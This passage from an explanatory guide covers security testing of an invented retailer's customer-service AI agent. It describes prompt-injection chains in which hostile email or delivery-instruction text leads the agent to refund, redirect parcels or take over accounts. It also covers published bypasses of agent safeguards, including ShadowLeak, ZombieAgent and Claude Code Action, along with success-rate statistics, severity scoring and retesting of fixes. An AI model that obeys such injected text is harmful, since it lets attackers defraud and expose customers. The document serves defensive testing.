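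The logs also need testing. The testers keep a list of every request they send and compare it with the harness's log and the payment system's. A refund made with the payment key alone will appear only in the payment system's log, so somebody has to compare the two logs to notice it. The testers also try to change or delete log entries using the agent's credentials. Even complete logs are of limited use if nobody reviews them properly. In the IBM tests, the existing monitoring didn't flag the attacks because they came from trusted internal services.

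If the courier's agent sends messages to the retailer's agent, the testers forge a message to see whether the harness accepts a false sender. They then check whether it accepts claims from the genuine sender without verifying them. If the real courier's agent writes "The customer has approved the new address," the harness should still look for the approval in the retailer's own records. The same misplaced trust can occur between stages of one product. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), one stage of a workflow built on OpenAI's coding agent could write information that the next stage treated as trusted.

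### One edit permission in Google's agent platform

The retailer's lists of what the agent may do omit who may change it. A flaw that Google finished fixing in June 2026 shows why that omission matters.

Google's Dialogflow CX lets developers add their own Python code to an agent. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that all the agents in one cloud project that used this feature ran their code in the same Google-managed environment, and that the file that executed the code could be changed. Anyone allowed to edit just one agent could replace that file and take control of the others without having to mislead a model. The replacement could then copy customers' conversations to an outside server, or make an agent ask customers to log in again and capture their passwords. Afterwards the attacker could restore the original code, and the console would look normal.

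The attack required a malicious insider or a compromised developer account, according to The Hacker News (2026). Varonis, which sells security products, tested it only in its own Google environment. But Google's response also supports the main finding, since a Google spokesperson said in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) that Google had "fully mitigated" the underlying issue.

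Both companies say they know of no real attack. That is only mildly reassuring, because the logs didn't record the replaced file or the added code. Varonis calls detection nearly impossible. The Hacker News is less pessimistic, because the first step, editing an agent, does leave an entry in the audit log. Google told Axios that customers needed to do nothing, while Varonis says that both companies recommend checking past edits. Checking takes little effort, so it is worthwhile for a company that used the feature before June.

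NIST's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail* records a similar, earlier flaw in Dialogflow that let developers with permission to edit an agent's outside connections gain rights over a whole project. Together with the tool flaw that Tenable found, that makes three cases in which permission to edit an agent gave more access than it appeared to. All three concern one platform, so they are little evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

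The retailer should list every account that can edit the system prompt, the tools or the code around them. The testers then use the weakest of those accounts to check whether they can reach another agent, a credential or the open internet, and whether the log would record it. They need the supplier's permission to test code that runs on the supplier's machines. Varonis found the flaw from inside an ordinary customer environment, so a retailer could learn something without access to the supplier's systems.

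### Small weaknesses that combine

Elad Meged of Novee Security, who attacked the coding agents of three AI companies, told Help Net Security that injection was only the entry point, and that the weaknesses were in how the harness determined what to trust. In one chain, the harness approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default. Neither step was wrong by itself, but together they exposed secrets. He also found that in Google's tool, a restriction the operator had configured didn't apply when the command ran. Testers should therefore check what a setting does in practice, not just how it is configured.

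SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (July 2026) describes what may be a longer chain. Rein Security reported a series of weaknesses in a major retailer's shopping assistant that could let attackers bypass its security controls. This is the published case closest to the invented agent, but also the hardest to judge. The account comes from Rein and the retailer is unnamed, so outsiders can't ask it whether the attack worked or what data was at risk. Rein also has a commercial interest. Its *Rein Enables The Next Wave of Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) promotes a product that runs beside the agent and contrasts it with proxies and gateways. A five-stage chain is plausible, given what other researchers have found, but the case is better used as an idea for a test than as evidence of how often shops are vulnerable.

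At the invented retailer, the testers chained together three findings that look minor separately. The address-change tool accepts fields it doesn't need. The tool's credential can change the email address on an account, which the agent has never done. The tool also doesn't check who owns the order.

The testers send one direct call that includes the victim's order number and replaces the email address on the victim's account with that of the attacker's second mailbox. When the attacker next writes from that mailbox, the harness matches her to the victim's account. She can then ask for the victim's address, redirect a parcel or request a refund, and every ownership check will pass. Credentials tied to the customer wouldn't help at this point, because the harness would obtain a token for the victim.

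The direct call succeeds every time. The testers then try the whole chain, starting from an ordinary email and with no access to the gateway. It works in two of 20 runs. In the other 18, the model never makes the call that changes the email address.

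## Measuring and reporting what was found

The takeover chain worked in only two of 20 runs, but one success would have been enough to prove the weakness. The account record has the attacker's email address in place of the victim's, and later failures don't change that. A failed run is much weaker evidence that the weakness is absent, because the next run may succeed.

### Reproduction rates

Suppose the testers attack another of the ten pairs, "delivery instructions" and "redirects a parcel". (The results are invented, like all the others for this agent.) The attacker puts hostile text in the delivery instructions for her own order, then emails an ordinary question about it. The agent looks up her order and reads the text. In six of 40 runs, it then changes the address on the victim's order to the attacker's. The address-change tool allows this because it doesn't check who owns the order.

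The attack succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts, a reproduction rate of 15%. A tester who tried it once would have had an 85% chance of seeing it fail, and one who tried it ten times would still have had about a 20% chance of never seeing it succeed. OWASP AI Exchange therefore asks testers to report observed rates instead of a single pass or fail, along with the steps to reproduce each finding.

Weaknesses in ordinary code rarely need a rate, although the race condition in the refund tests does.

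Forty runs are a small sample, so the true rate may not be 15%. The testers can show the uncertainty with a 95% Wilson interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For six successes in 40 runs, this gives about 7% to 29%. Narrowing the range takes many more runs, and 60 successes in 400 would give 12% to 19%. Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), but it works badly for small samples and low rates. For the takeover's two successes in 20 runs, it gives −3% to 23%, although a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval for the same runs is 3% to 30%.

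The interval covers only chance variation between runs of one attack on one system. A better-written attack or a new model version could produce a success rate well outside it.

Testers can also inflate an attack's success rate without meaning to. Suppose they try 50 wordings ten times each and report the best one, which worked four times. Even if every wording had a true success rate of 15%, the chance that at least one would work four or more times is 92%. Testers should use these runs only to choose a wording, then measure its success rate in new runs.

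### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can keep sending emails doesn't need a high success rate. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. When p is 15%, all 20 attempts fail about 4% of the time, so at least one succeeds about 96% of the time. The table also gives the results for the two ends of the interval.

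| Attempts | Rate of 7% | Rate of 15% | Rate of 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15% | 29% |
| 5 | 30% | 56% | 82% |
| 10 | 52% | 80% | 97% |
| 20 | 77% | 96% | More than 99% |

An attacker with 20 attempts will probably succeed even if the true success rate is only 7%. The exact rate therefore matters less than whether the retailer limits the number of attempts.

The formula can also be badly wrong, as it was for CAISI's five malicious tasks. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion. The success rate after 25 attempts should therefore have been almost 100%, but NIST reports 80%.

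This is probably because the tasks had different success rates. For example, five tasks with success rates of 95%, 90%, 80%, 20% and 0% (invented figures, not CAISI's) average 57%. After 25 attempts at each, the first four will almost certainly have succeeded at least once and the fifth will not, so the average rises to 80%. Testers should therefore apply the formula to each finding separately, not to an average across findings.

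The same problem can arise within one finding. Suppose all six redirected parcels came from the ten runs in which the attacker's email was part of a long thread. The rate is then 60% with a long thread and may be close to zero without one. An attacker who knows this will need only two or three attempts. Testers should read the successful runs for anything they have in common before reporting a single rate.

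Attempts can also affect each other. The agent might store a note about a suspicious request, which could make later attempts harder, or the attacker might learn from each refusal and write a better email. The formula gives a useful rough estimate when someone sends the same text to a fresh session each time, but a poor one when the attacker or the agent adapts over many attempts.

### Ranking findings by severity

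OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome just because it seldom occurred in testing. To judge how severe a finding is, testers need to ask what the attack would cost, whether anyone could undo it, what access the attacker needs, how many customers it could reach, whether its effects outlast the session, and whether anyone would notice in time.

The retailer's report includes the takeover, the redirected parcel and a smaller weakness, which is that the agent's refusals reveal which order numbers exist.

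| | Account takeover | Redirected parcel | Order numbers revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction rate | 2 of 20 | 6 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| Consequence | Attacker can see the victim's address, redirect parcels and request refunds | Victim loses one parcel | Attacker learns which numbers exist |
| Reversibility | Staff can restore the account but can't take back a disclosed address | None after delivery | None, but little harm by itself |
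| Access needed | A mailbox and the victim's order number | A customer account and the victim's order number | A customer account |
| Reach | Any customer with an order, one at a time | Any customer with an unsent order | All orders |
| Persistence | Until staff restore the email address | One order | None |
| Detection | Poor, because the retailer's emails now go to the attacker | Victim may notice a changed address | Staff could notice many failed lookups |

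The takeover should come first, although it has the lowest reproduction rate. It makes several of the forbidden outcomes possible, and the victim stops receiving the emails that might have warned her. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The redirected parcel comes second. The order numbers come third, even though that attack works every time. The report should link this finding to the other two because both need a valid order number.

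Good detection can lower a finding's severity. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to consider how the response to an alert, and its speed, would limit the damage. For example, an alert about a changed delivery address is nearly useless unless staff read it before the courier collects the parcel.

### Scoring systems

Many testing firms use a standard scale, which makes reports easier to compare but can hide an unlikely but damaging flaw. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5 (*What's in a Pentest Report*). A score of 25 is Critical, 16 to 24 is High and 5 to 15 is Medium (*Severity Levels*).

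Suppose a tester gives the takeover an impact of 5 and, because it worked in only two of 20 runs, a likelihood of 2, for a score of 10. The order-number weakness, with an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 5, also scores 10, so both are Medium. But the tester mistakenly rated the likelihood that a single attempt would succeed. An attacker could easily make 20 attempts, so a likelihood of 4 is more reasonable, which raises the takeover's score to 20, or High.

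#### CVSS

The best-known severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its current version, 4.0, has separate measures for the effect on the vulnerable system and on other systems connected to it. This suits agents, because an attack on an agent often does its damage in a connected payment system or database.

NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* describes CVSS as a measure of severity, not of risk. The base score doesn't include what an attacker would gain from this retailer. FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, says in its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, that the base score reflects the worst case for the threat and the environment until an assessor adjusts it. CVSS records attack complexity only as low or high, which is too coarse to distinguish an attack that works 10% of the time from one that works 60%.

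#### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to adapt CVSS to agents. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Spektion (2026), a security vendor, reports that this version was still current in the middle of the year and describes the system as early-stage.

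An assessor calculates the score in four steps:

1. Find the weakness's CVSS 4.0 base score.
2. Give the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features and add them up. The features are autonomy, powerful tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, contact with other agents, and the ability to modify itself.
3. Calculate the uplift, which is (10 − base score) × (sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier. The multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical.
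4. Add the uplift to the base score, then multiply by 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones or 0.67 for strong ones.

For the retailer's agent, autonomy, control by natural language, unpredictability and memory might each score 1, and tools, context and opacity 0.5 each, for a sum of 5.5. If the takeover has an invented base score of 8.0, the uplift is 2 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 1.1, and the final score is 9.1, which is Critical. With invented base scores of 6.0 and 5.0, the redirected parcel scores 8.1 and the order numbers score 7.7, both High.

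The order is right, but the uplift has made a minor leak look almost as serious as a stolen parcel. All ten of OWASP's worked examples end up High or Critical, although four started with a Medium or Low CVSS score. High scores aren't surprising in examples of what OWASP considers the core risks, but a scale that puts most findings in its top two bands gives limited help in deciding what to fix first. The assessor can also change the result considerably, because OWASP's method scores the ten features separately for each weakness. If the assessor gives the order-number leak a sum of 3 instead of 5.5, its score falls to 6.5, or Medium.

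The formula does not include a measured reproduction rate. Its mitigation factor also needs care, because even the maximum score of 10 falls to 6.7, or Medium, if the assessor rates the mitigations as strong. OWASP reserves the "strong" rating for mitigations validated under realistic conditions, and it describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional.

The list of features may be more useful than the score. When the base score is low and the uplift is large, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory or requiring more approvals, because patching the technical flaw alone would achieve little. The takeover's base score is already high, so that advice doesn't fit, and the retailer should first add the missing ownership check and remove the permission to change email addresses.

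For now, the retailer is probably better off ranking findings by consequence and the other questions above, and printing any standard score beside them. The report should name the version of the scale, because Cobalt's testers also give each finding a CVSS 3.1 score, while AIVSS requires CVSS 4.0, and OWASP warns that the two versions aren't directly comparable.

It is best not to give the whole test a single score. OWASP says that an average of its scores has no meaningful interpretation, because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. Cobalt adds up the risks of individual findings to get an "aggregated risk". In such a sum, three order-number leaks at 10 points each would outweigh an account takeover at 20.

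### What the report must record

The report should let someone who wasn't present repeat each attack and tell whether the result has changed. This is an invented entry for the redirected parcel.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version name and settings, with the dates of the runs |
| Prompts | System prompt version 14, with a full copy in the evidence file |
| Tools | All five tools, with the descriptions given to the model |
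| Permissions | The address-change credential can edit any customer's order |
| Route | Delivery instructions at checkout, order lookup, model, address-change tool |
| Attacker's access | An ordinary customer account and the victim's order number |
| Runs | 6 successes in 40 in the staging copy (15%, interval 7% to 29%), with the wording fixed beforehand; confirmed in production on the third attempt |
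| Near misses | In nine other runs, the model requested the change but gave an invalid order number |
| Logs | Reference numbers and times of every tool call, and the address record before and after |
| Consequence | The attacker receives the victim's parcel, and no alert reaches staff |
| Untested | The same attack through attachments |

The exact model version matters because a provider may offer several versions under similar names, and a new one can change the attack's success rate. The prompts matter because changing them can also change the rate. If the retailer later adds a sentence to the system prompt and the attack stops working, the testers can use the saved copy to check whether that sentence stopped it.

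The near misses help the retailer judge how close the agent came to doing more harm. An attacker who could reliably supply valid order numbers might succeed in 15 of the 40 runs instead of six.

Reports should also explain what stopped the failed attacks. A *security assessment report template* includes a place for strengths as well as weaknesses. For an agent, the report should record whether the model refused or the harness blocked the call.

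The list of untested areas, including the six pairs that the retailer left out, belongs on the first page, beside the summary of findings.

A complete report contains working attacks, so the testers should keep the exact wording of the attacks in a separate file with restricted access. The main report can then go to managers, suppliers or auditors without showing every reader how to carry out an attack, such as redirecting a parcel.

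### How many findings companies fix

Many of the weaknesses that testers report remain unfixed. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), produced with Cobalt, reports that testers rated 32% of findings in AI and language-model applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all Cobalt's penetration tests. Clients had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% the year before but still the lowest share for any type of test. For APIs, the share was 77.3%, according to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026).

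Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years, with the results analysed by Cyentia after sensitive details were removed. Cobalt's other descriptions of the sample differ. Its press release, *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, gives "more than 2,700 organizations", while *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) gives over 1,500 customers. The AI figures presumably come from a much smaller group, since most of the tests would have been of other software.

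Cobalt has a commercial interest in the results because it sells penetration tests. Its testers also assigned the risk ratings, and its chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, uses the press release to recommend continuous testing. Cyentia's involvement makes errors in the analysis less likely but doesn't affect who was in the sample.

The clients aren't a random sample of companies that use AI, because they wanted a test, could afford one, and chose which applications to submit. They may have picked the ones that worried them most, which would make AI look more dangerous than it is. Companies that never test could have worse systems, which would make AI look safer than it is. Nobody can tell from this data which effect is larger.

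The 32% and 12% figures are also easy to misread because both are shares of findings. Suppose a test of an ordinary website produces 25 findings and a test of an AI application produces nine, with three high-risk findings in each. The high-risk shares are 12% and 33%, even though both tests found the same number of high-risk weaknesses. The data covers chatbots as well as agents, so it can't be used as a direct estimate for an agent that can pay refunds.

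The improvement from 21% to 38% is uncertain. Cyentia treats both figures as resolution rates for high-risk findings, but Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) presented the 21% as the share of flaws resolved in generative AI applications, without limiting it to high-risk ones. A change in Cobalt's clients between years could also explain some of the rise.

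Ollmann attributes the low resolution rate largely to problems inside the models, which a client's security team often can't fix directly. That explanation is plausible for prompt injection, which made up 37.6% of the AI findings in Cobalt's breakdown. It is less convincing for what Cobalt calls excessive agency, meaning that a model has more access than it should. Excessive agency made up only 4% of findings but had one of the higher severity figures, at 37.5%. The retailer's own engineers can fix all three of its findings, because they depend on missing checks, excess permissions and error messages that reveal too much.

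The median time to resolve a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 to 36 days. Cobalt argues that clients had fixed only the easy findings the year before and were now working on harder ones. That may be right, but the median covers only findings that clients resolved. If a company fixes four findings in ten days and never fixes the other six, its median is still ten days. Wade Baker, a co-founder of Cyentia, makes this point in Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story* and prefers a half-life, the time to resolve half of all findings, including those still open. In the 2026 data, the half-life for high-risk findings of every kind was 10 days for the best tenth of organisations and 249 days for the worst.

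Managers may not know which group they are in. In the accompanying survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57% of executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixes, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. The retailer's managers should ask for a list of open findings, with the date the testers reported each one.

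## Why a fix has to be tested again

A list of open findings helps the retailer's managers only if the findings removed from it have actually been fixed. Some changes stop the attack described in the report without fixing the weakness that allowed it. Such a change looks successful to the engineer who made it, because the attack no longer works.

### Seven responses to one refund finding

In the toaster attack, a customer's email made the agent refund somebody else's order in six of 20 runs (an invented result, like all results for this agent). The model followed the attacker's text, and no code checked whether the order belonged to the person asking. The retailer cannot guarantee that a model will never follow hostile text, but it can add the missing check. For this finding, a fix is therefore a change that makes the refund fail even when the model follows the attacker's text, while a change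 that only makes the attack harder is a mitigation.

The retailer's engineers propose seven changes.

| Change | Type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the refund tool and revoke the payment key | Fix | The same missing check in the address-change tool |
| Check in code that the order belongs to the person asking | Fix | Use of the payment key by a program that skips this code; refunds after an account takeover |
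| Replace the shared key with credentials tied to one customer | Fix | Forged sender addresses; refunds after an account takeover |
| Require a clerk's approval for every refund | Mitigation | Clerks who approve a false request |
| Filter incoming emails for hostile text | Mitigation | New wordings, and text that arrives by another route |
| Tell the model to refund only the sender's own orders | Mitigation | Any text that overrides the instruction |
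| Switch to a more resistant model | Mitigation | Attacks that still work on the new model |

Removing the tool is the surest of these fixes, but it is easy to do incompletely. If an engineer deletes the refund tool from the model's tool list but leaves the function running on the gateway, the hostile email stops working, but a direct call to the function still issues a refund. With the tool removed, staff must also issue every $60 kettle refund by hand, which is the work the retailer wanted the agent to do.

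The ownership check keeps refunds automatic, so it is probably the best choice. It belongs in a small service that is the only program with the payment key, because a check in the harness would miss requests from other programs. It still won't stop refunds after an account takeover, so the engineers also have to repair the address-change tool.

"Narrowing the credential" could mean tying it to one customer or capping the payment key at $200. Tying it to one customer fixes this finding, provided that the refund service compares the customer with the owner of the order. The cap does not fix it, because the toaster costs $90, but it is still sensible because it limits what a thief could take in one refund.

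Requiring approval makes a person do a check that the software should do. If the clerk used to see ten refunds a day and now sees 150 (both numbers are invented), she will probably spend less time on each. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (Spânu and Shadwell, 2026) warns that frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking, and gives this as a reason to avoid strict rules on which websites its agents may open. The clerk is more likely to catch an improper refund if her screen shows who owns the order, but software that can check ownership for her can also refuse the refund itself.

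The last three changes affect only the text that reaches the model or the way the model responds to it. They can still be worth making because they lower an attack's success rate, but they rarely bring it to zero. Suppose a new model cuts the toaster attack's success rate from 30% to 5%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails still has about a 64% chance of at least one refund (1 − 0.95^20).

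The retailer could sensibly make several of these changes in turn. On the day it receives the finding, it sends every refund to the approval queue, which takes one configuration change. Over the next two weeks, its engineers write the ownership check and move the payment key into the new service. The retailer then makes small refunds automatic again. Until the testers have confirmed that the check works, the list should show the finding as mitigated, with the date.

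### Binding rules and guidance

Companies that must comply with PCI DSS have to test again after a fix. Under Requirement 11.4.4, they must correct the exploitable weaknesses that a penetration test finds, in line with their own assessment of each risk, and "penetration testing is repeated to verify the corrections." Assessors check compliance by examining the test results, so a closed ticket should not be enough. Companies must also keep the results of tests and fixes for at least 12 months.

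Version 3.2.1 of the PCI standard, from 2018, already had an equivalent of the retesting rule, numbered 11.3.3, according to Cloudaware's *11.4.4 Exploitable vulnerabilities and security weaknesses found during penetration testing are corrected*, which matches requirements across versions. The PCI Security Standards Council describes version 4.0.1 as a limited revision that neither added nor deleted requirements.

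The rule has two limits that matter to the retailer. First, the standard offers a "customized approach", under which a company designs its own controls to meet a stated objective. The objective for 11.4.4 is only that the company has mitigated the weaknesses. It doesn't mention a repeated test, though an assessor would presumably still ask for evidence. Second, the toaster refund may expose no card data, so an assessor may never ask about it. If the retailer wants a retest of every serious finding, it should write that into its contract with the testers.

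OWASP AI Exchange, which is voluntary guidance, describes a general eight-step procedure for testing AI systems. In the seventh step, the owner carries out mitigations and calculates the residual risk. The eighth is to retest the system. This order is sensible because, until the system is retested, the residual risk is an estimate that assumes the mitigations work. Tests of agents follow the same steps, including the retest, over a larger set of targets.

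NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* gives weaker support than people might expect. It sets out at least four steps for carrying out repairs:

1. Try the change on a test system that replicates the real one.
2. Get approval from whoever controls changes to the system.
3. Make the change and verify it.
4. Update the plan to show what is complete, partly complete or waiting.

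For the third step, NIST's guide (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) allows an audit of the system, a retest, or a document in which the responsible staff sign off on the work, so a company could follow the guide without ever retesting. NIST notes that the signed document is cheaper in the short term but that skipping technical checks carries risks. The guide offers practical recommendations and is not meant to be a complete testing programme.

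NIST says that testers can verify a change only by performing "a mirror copy of the original test". That may be enough for a missing software patch, but the toaster finding needs more than a mirror copy, because a mail filter that blocks the original email would pass it. Administrators who learn of a weakness during a test often want to repair it and have the testers check it immediately, but NIST advises testers to insist on the normal process for changes. NIST also describes staff who tighten their settings for a test and loosen them afterwards, which a retest on the day of the repair would miss.

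### What happened to 1,237 fixes

The best available figures on failed fixes come from AppSec Labs, a security testing firm that reviewed its own records from October 2021 to August 2026. The firm had reported 4,956 findings to clients, who asked it to check their fixes for 1,237 of them, about a quarter. Testers repeated the original attack for each of these and reached a definite verdict on 1,159.

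| What the testers concluded in the end | Number of fixes | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness was gone | 846 | 73.0% |
| The weakness remained | 176 | 15.2% |
| Part of the weakness remained | 131 | 11.3% |
| The client had only made the attack harder | 6 | 0.5% |

About 27% of the fixes that clients believed were finished did not fully remove the weakness. This figure is based on the final results, after as many rounds of retesting as each client asked for. Some clients may have fixed the remaining weaknesses later without telling the firm.

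AppSec Labs also reports that only 42% of fixes were right at the first look, but that figure is less reliable. The first verdicts add up to 1,170, not 1,159, and 337 of them are labelled "Mitigated but not verified". The firm explains these as cases where, for example, a new filter rule blocked the testers' exact attack but left the weakness in place. However, 322 more fixes passed in the end than at first, and second retests can't explain all of them. The firm says that 1,081 fixes needed only one retest, so at most 156 can have had a second. Perhaps many of the 337 were still waiting for a check, in which case considerably more than 42% were right the first time. The final verdicts are better figures to use because they don't depend on that label.

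According to the firm, the most common kind of partial fix repairs only the example in the report. For instance, the testers show that a user can open record 1,041 without permission, and the developer adds a check to that page but leaves the same flaw in the neighbouring page. In other cases, the developer validates the input on the route that the testers used but forgets a second route to the same code.

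Both mistakes would be easy to make at the retailer. An engineer who reads a report about toaster refunds will add the ownership check to the refund tool. The report may also mention that the address-change tool lacks the check, but that tool had no part in the toaster attack. If the engineer forgets to fix that tool, the original email will fail every time, but the attacker can still redirect the toaster to their own house.

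These are one firm's records, and nobody outside it can check them. The firm sells penetration tests, so it benefits when readers conclude that fixes need checking. Its clients also chose which fixes to have retested. The other three-quarters of findings could be in a worse state if clients chose the fixes they were most sure of, or the failure rate for all fixes could be lower if they sent the difficult ones for a second opinion.

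AppSec Labs also doesn't report agents separately, and most of the examples concern ordinary web software, in which a check either exists or doesn't. Fixes to agents may fail more often because engineers can settle for rewording a prompt, but this is a guess.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Two reports about ChatGPT show how a second weakness can follow a repaired one. OpenAI's Deep Research agent can read a user's mailbox to write a report on its contents. On 18 June 2025, the security company Radware told OpenAI about a weakness it named ShadowLeak, which let one hostile email make the agent send private data to an attacker. By early August, OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, and it marked the report as resolved on 3 September, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Radware had seen no real attacks that used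 ShadowLeak.

On 26 September, 23 days after OpenAI closed the first report, Radware reported another weakness, ZombieAgent. It also let an attacker take private data from services that a user had connected to ChatGPT. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that the attack got past the safeguards OpenAI had strengthened after ShadowLeak. The timeline in Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows that Bugcrowd, the platform that received the report, reproduced the attack on 30 September and forwarded it to OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the weakness on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Radware published the details on 8 January 2026.

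Radware promotes its own protection for agents, so it has a reason to make such weaknesses sound alarming. But Bugcrowd's reproduction and OpenAI's repairs are good evidence that both weaknesses were real.

The August fix probably stopped the first attack, so a retest that only repeated that attack would have passed. But the later attack used a different route and affected more than Deep Research. A stranger could still obtain users' private data, which was the outcome users cared about. Zvika Babo, a Radware researcher who had worked on the first attack, found the second, which suggests that people who know the original weakness are well placed to look for what a fix has missed.

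OpenAI doesn't promise more than this in its statements. After ShadowLeak, a spokesperson told The Record that the company was continually improving its safeguards. In a January 2026 post, Spânu and Shadwell describe a safeguard that checks the web addresses an agent opens. They guarantee only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. OpenAI calls the safeguard one of several layers and says the wider problem is "not a one-time fix". Elsewhere, OpenAI describes the same safeguard as a "mitigation strategy" for when an attacker has already convinced the agent. The safeguard either blocks the transmission or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation.

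OpenAI is similarly frank about Lockdown Mode, a setting it began offering to ordinary accounts in June 2026. According to the help text quoted by Willison (2026), the setting limits outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't keep hostile text out of what ChatGPT reads, and that text can still make an answer wrong. Lockdown Mode is therefore a mitigation, but a buyer who read only that OpenAI had "fixed" an injection weakness might assume it gave much more protection.

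A sound safeguard also has to cover every feature that needs it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* warns that some OpenAI developers might not know about the link safeguard and so might not adopt it. The retailer runs the same risk whenever somebody adds a tool, because the new tool might lack the ownership check.

### Repeated patches to Claude Code Action

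The longest published series of repairs to one agent concerns Claude Code Action, Anthropic's default setup for running its coding agent automatically on a software project. Elad Meged of Novee Security told Help Net Security in July 2026 that each time he reported a finding, Anthropic's patch changed what the harness treated as safe, and the change showed him where to look next. By the last round, he said, he was recovering secrets by a route that every earlier patch had left open.

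Meged says that each patch closed the specific hole he had reported, and that the fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy". Anthropic also paid him a bounty in every round. But he objects that paying for one bypass at a time lets a company treat each as a separate bug and close it, even when they all come from the same design flaw.

Other records confirm part of this account. According to Underhill's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned the identifier CVE-2026-54316. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published its entry, *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), on 23 June. It lists the severity as medium and the affected versions of Claude Code as 0.2.54 until 2.1.163. In the advisory, which GitLab reproduces, Anthropic thanks Novee and says that users with automatic updates already have the fix. The description of the earlier rounds comes from Meged himself,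 who builds agents for automated penetration testing at Novee.

The advisory also tells users who update by hand to install the latest version. A supplier's fix doesn't protect a company that hasn't installed it. If the retailer is relying on a supplier's patch to fix a finding, its testers should confirm which version the agent is running before they accept that the weakness is gone.

Meged recommends a structural fix, in which the harness checks again whether an action is safe when another component uses the result. For the retailer, the refund service would look up who owns the order just before paying, whatever the harness decided earlier. Google made a change of this broader kind after Meged attacked its tool. It changed which inputs the tool trusts when no person is watching, even though this broke some existing set-ups. OpenAI separated the stages of its workflow and documented that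 the file he had abused is untrusted, but Underhill notes the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

A structural fix should last longer than a patch that blocks one route, because an attacker who finds a new route still faces the same check. It is also a bigger change with more room for mistakes, so it needs a retest at least as much.

The ChatGPT reports and Meged's account show that companies with large security teams and strong reasons to fix a flaw properly can block the attack they know about and still leave a related one open. The retailer's engineers have less time and less practice, so they shouldn't expect to do better. These cases can't show how often fixes to agents fail, because researchers publish when they get past a fix and seldom when they try and fail.

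### Objections to retesting

Developers should check their own fixes, because this catches simple mistakes before anyone pays a tester, but they shouldn't be the only ones to confirm them. A developer usually repeats the attack in the report, and AppSec Labs found that a partial fix passes this check. Developers also tend to test the code as they understand it. A developer who didn't know that the address-change tool accepted an email address won't test whether it still does. PCI SSC requires organisational independence for penetration tests of systems in its scope, whether the testers are employees or outsiders, and the same reasoning applies to confirming a fix.

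The objection is stronger for very simple changes. If the retailer has revoked a key, anyone can try it and see that the payment system rejects it. A colleague could do that in five minutes and save the result, so having a tester repeat the check would add little.

Another common objection is the time that retesting takes. AppSec Labs says that clients took a median of 33 days to submit a fix, and that it gave its verdict a median of 0.2 days (about five hours) later. Those figures are elapsed time, not hours worked, and an agent needs repeated runs where ordinary software may need one. If the retailer allows half a day to retest each of its three main findings (an invented estimate), the total is a day and a half, compared with ten days for the original test. Most of the repeated runs can happen overnight in the staging copy.

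The firm's figures also suggest that the testers' fee isn't the main obstacle. It charges nothing extra for retests, yet among customers with at least ten findings, 28 had never asked for one and only six had every finding checked. The median customer had 19% of findings checked. AppSec Labs attributes the difference to whether the retest was part of the original agreement, because the people who would arrange one move on to other work after the report arrives. It publishes no comparison to support this, and the clients' engineering time might matter as much. But agreeing on the retest before the first test begins takes almost no effort, and it gives somebody a date to work towards. If the budget is too small, the retailer should retest the account takeover first and accept a colleague's check on the order-number leak.

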